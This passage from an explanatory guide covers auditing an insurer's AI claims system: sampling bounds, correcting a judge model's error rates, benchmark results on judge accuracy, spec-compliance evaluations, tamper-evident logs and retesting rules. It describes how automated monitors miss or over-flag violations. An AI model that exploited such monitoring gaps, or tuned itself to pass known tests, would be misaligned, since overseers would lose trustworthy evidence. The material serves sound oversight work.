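Dividing 11 breaches by 400 claims would give 2.8%, which is far too high because half the sample came from files with two reports, a group that makes up only 5% of the claims. A simple random sample of 400 would have contained only about 20 of these files, probably with one breach among them. The overall figure is still uncertain, because one breach in the 200 files sampled from the large group is compatible with a breach rate of up to 2.35% in that group.

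Running 30 test claims ten times each produces 300 results but not 300 independent cases. If each claim gives the same result every time, the auditor has only 30 cases, and finding no breach supports an upper bound on the breach rate of 9.5% instead of 1%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore group all runs of a case together in their statistics, and they also require cases from the same patient or customer to be grouped. Repeated runs still show how stable a decision is.

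When an auditor tests four rules, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 20%. To be 95% confident in all four bounds at once, the auditor needs 437 clean cases per rule instead of 299.

### Correcting for the errors of an automated checker

At 20 minutes per file, reading 299 claims takes about 100 hours. An auditor may therefore want a judge model to check several thousand claims and people to read only a few hundred. The judge's errors then distort the result, but the auditor can measure and correct for them.

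Let s be the share of breaches that the checker catches, t the share of compliant records that it clears, and θ the true breach rate. The share of records it flags is

f = s · θ + (1 − t) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

If the checker catches 90% of breaches, clears 95% of compliant records and flags 8% of all records, then

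θ = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 = 3.5%

In 1,000 records, the checker would catch 32 of about 35 breaches. It would also flag 48 compliant records, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

The estimate is less certain than it looks, because the 90% and the 95% are themselves estimated from human-labelled records. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the checker reads 2,000 claims and the auditor measured its errors on 100 breaches and 200 compliant records, the interval runs from 0 to about 7%. With 1,000 compliant records, it narrows to between 1.4% and 5.7%. When breaches are rare, labelling more compliant records helps most, because a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects nearly every record.

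In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model searched 2,977 British police incident logs for signs of four kinds of vulnerability. The correction lowered all four estimates, but the intervals stayed wide, partly because people had checked only a small sample.

The formula can't correct the results of a checker that flags nothing, because when f is zero it gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. In one batch of 100 conversations, the coffee assistant's gate reported no failures, while human readers found 23 defects.

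Code should do the strict checks first, because it makes fewer mistakes. *ScopeBench* (2026) counts the violations that a program can prove, then applies the correction only to the judge's findings on the rest. If code finds breaches in 2% of claims and the corrected estimate for the others is 3.5%, the total is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.035 = 5.4%

The auditor also has to measure the checker's errors per claim, not per step. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that false alarms add up when a single one flags the whole case. A checker that examines 20 steps in each claim, with a 1% false-alarm rate per step, would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of compliant claims.

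### How well judge models detect violations

Published tests can't supply these error rates for the insurer, but they show how widely the rates vary. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, generated 318 customer-service conversations, 122 of them about insurance. They planted violations by giving the simulated agent altered rules, then asked judge models which rule governed each of its turns and whether it had broken that rule. These are the percentages for insurance:

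| Judge model | Violations flagged | Compliant turns judged correctly | Whole conversations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.7 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9 | 85.7 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 91.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 82.7 | 11.3 |

A judge also had to name the right rule, so the third column isn't a false-alarm rate. The violations were harder to spot than average because the researchers preferred ones that another judge model had missed.

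GPT-5's mistakes matter more to the insurer than its score. In 70% of the violations it missed, it had matched the turn to the wrong rule. In the airline conversations, it often accepted replies in which the agent kept talking instead of transferring the customer to a person. In healthcare, it missed cases where the agent failed to request a document. An insurer that used such a judge to check rules 2 and 3 could miss the same kinds of breaches.

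Newer models still have this problem. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 found one of the five violations that people had confirmed in a sample of 30 runs. The committee agreed with the people on 24 of the 30 runs, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on the 25 that had no violation.

Other judges flag far too many instances. *PROBE* (2026) reports on one that marked 77% of 207 instances as violations, while human readers marked 20%. It caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct. The published counts give an s + t − 1 of about 0.17 for this judge, so the correction would multiply any sampling error in the flag rate by almost six.

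The same judge can be more accurate on one set of records than on another. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), the share of the judge's flags that were right ranged from 47% on simulated university records to 90% on emails from the company Enron. The auditor therefore has to test the checker on the insurer's own files.

Agreement between two judges cannot replace this test, because both can miss the same violations. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses, which is evidence only of their consistency. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) points out that a judge that marks every response as compliant is perfectly reliable but detects no violations.

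An auditor can use pairs here as well. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some of the faults left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those runs, but it flagged their clean originals just as often. The useful measure is therefore the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on their clean originals, which was zero. Likewise, a checker that reads only the insurer's finished record can't determine whether the claim reached a reviewer.

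The auditor can also keep the claim the same and change the rule. If the auditor raises the limit to 8,000 euros in the checker's instructions, the checker should stop flagging a 7,400-euro payment. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) found that many correct compliance verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted, swapped or negated the rule, though models responded to these changes much more often when the rule decided the outcome.

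### Audits against published behaviour specifications

Some AI developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, and researchers have tested models against them much as an auditor would test the insurer's system. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 20 prompts for each statement in the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 2,360 prompts in total, and had models judge the answers. When each developer's own model was the judge, compliance was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The three specifications contain different rules, so these figures are a poor way to rank the developers. All the models are also now old.

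One example from the paper shows why an auditor should read the failures before counting them. Under OpenAI's specification, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but they should also give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life.

More recently, OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested models on 596 prompts and reported compliance ranging from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. The grader scored each answer five times, and the median counted. People checked the grading notes by labelling sample answers to every prompt and comparing the verdicts. These are good precautions, but OpenAI was grading its own models, and the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model. Guo and Wolfe caution that the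 prompts are simple everyday requests and that the absolute scores don't reflect how important or common each situation is.

A model can also fail a test because the rules are flawed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three judge models assess five OpenAI models against the company's specification. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the wording differently. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers differed most, but in only 0.7% of those where they differed least. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or were ambiguous.

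The insurer's rules contain a contradiction of this kind. If a file lacks the repair estimate and the plumber and surveyor also disagree, rule 2 requires a question and rule 3 requires a reviewer, but the decision field can hold only one value. A tester who marked either answer as a breach would be attributing a fault in the rules to the model.

### What each level of access allows

Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how a model behaves from evidence about the developer's processes. An auditor of the insurer needs both, and the auditor's access determines how much of each is available.

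| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether test claims received the right answers | Whether a person reviewed anything, and whether real claims receive the same treatment |
| Outputs and logs | How many real claims skipped a required review, and which versions were in use | Whether the logs are complete and true |
| Outputs, logs, configuration and code | Whether any path through the code leads to payment above 5,000 euros without review | Whether the live system runs this code, and how the model handles fuzzy conditions |

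An auditor who sees only outputs can prove that the system broke a rule, but not that it is unable to break one. For strict rules, an auditor who can read the code can prove this too. For example, if the software's account has no permission to change policy dates, the auditor doesn't need to test the system with 299 requests to backdate a policy.

The auditor can confirm that the live system runs the code under review by comparing digital fingerprints of the two or by building the software independently. Chan suggests a stronger method for AI developers, in which the hardware signs a statement that outsiders can use to verify that the live system prompt matches the published one. Chan presents this method as something developers could plan for, and it may slow the system down.

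### Complete and unaltered logs

A missing log entry can hide a missed escalation. To check for missing entries, the auditor compares the number of log entries with counts from records that the claims software doesn't control, such as the bank's list of payments and the model provider's bill for requests. The auditor can also send a few test claims through the normal channel without warning and look for them in the log a month later. If the insurer assigns each claim a serial number when it arrives, a deleted entry leaves a gap in the sequence.

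A chain of hashes makes later changes visible. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes an entry from March, its hash and all later ones no longer match. The insurer could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so it should send the latest hash to the auditor every day. These hashes prove that an entry hasn't changed since the auditor received the hash covering it, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it.

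Every entry should identify the versions of the model, prompt, schema, validator, routing code and policy text, as well as the reviewer if there was one. Chatrath and colleagues tie each test result to a similar set of versions, with exact build identifiers and the random seeds used for sampling. When something changes, they create a new record instead of reinterpreting the old one. The insurer has to keep these entries for as long as the law requires, and without them the auditor can't tell which system a result describes.

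### Which changes require a new test

An audit result applies to the system that the auditor tested. Chatrath and colleagues' rules for their clinical systems distinguish three kinds of change, which translate to the insurer as follows:

| What changes | Example | What the insurer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | A review costs 40 euros instead of 25 | Recalculate from the saved results |
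| The scoring | A new definition of conflicting evidence | Score the saved runs again, or rerun cases that lack information the new definition needs |
| The system or its claims | A new model, prompt or tool, or the first claims for storm damage | Run the tests again |

Lowering the review limit to 4,000 euros could belong in either of the last two rows. If only the routing code uses the limit, the insurer can replay saved records. If the limit also appears in the prompt, the model may write different records, so the insurer has to rerun the tests.

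Simpson and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the insurer's model may change without the insurer knowing. Running a small, fixed set of test claims every week would reveal large changes.

If the insurer corrects a fault found in the audit, the auditor can rerun the old test claims to check that the correction works on them. The results no longer indicate how the system performs on unfamiliar claims, because the insurer has adjusted it to pass the old ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require new held-out cases after any such change.

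### The four rules and their tests

| Rule | Test | Evidence obtained | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cite a policy clause and a file item | Altered quotations sent to the validator, and a search for every quotation in last year's records | Invented quotations can't pass, and none did | Whether the quotations justify the decision and the model relied on them |
| 2. Ask for missing documents | Pairs with and without a required document | How often the system names the right document | Gaps that no list of required documents covers |
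| 3. Review sums above 5,000 euros | Claims just below and above the limit, code inspection, and reconciliation of all payments | A complete count of missed escalations | Split claims, and payments missing from every list |
| 3. Review denials | Reconciliation of denial letters with the queue and review times | Whether a person signed before each letter went out | Whether the reviewer assessed the claim or only signed |
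| 3. Review conflicting evidence | Pairs with one changed report, and a random sample of unreviewed claims | An upper bound on the share of overlooked conflicts | Conflicts that the readers also missed, and disagreement about what a conflict is |
| 4. Refuse requests outside its authority | Forbidden requests, a search of the logs for attempts, and inspection of permissions | The software's account can't make the change | Other accounts, and staff who make the change by hand |
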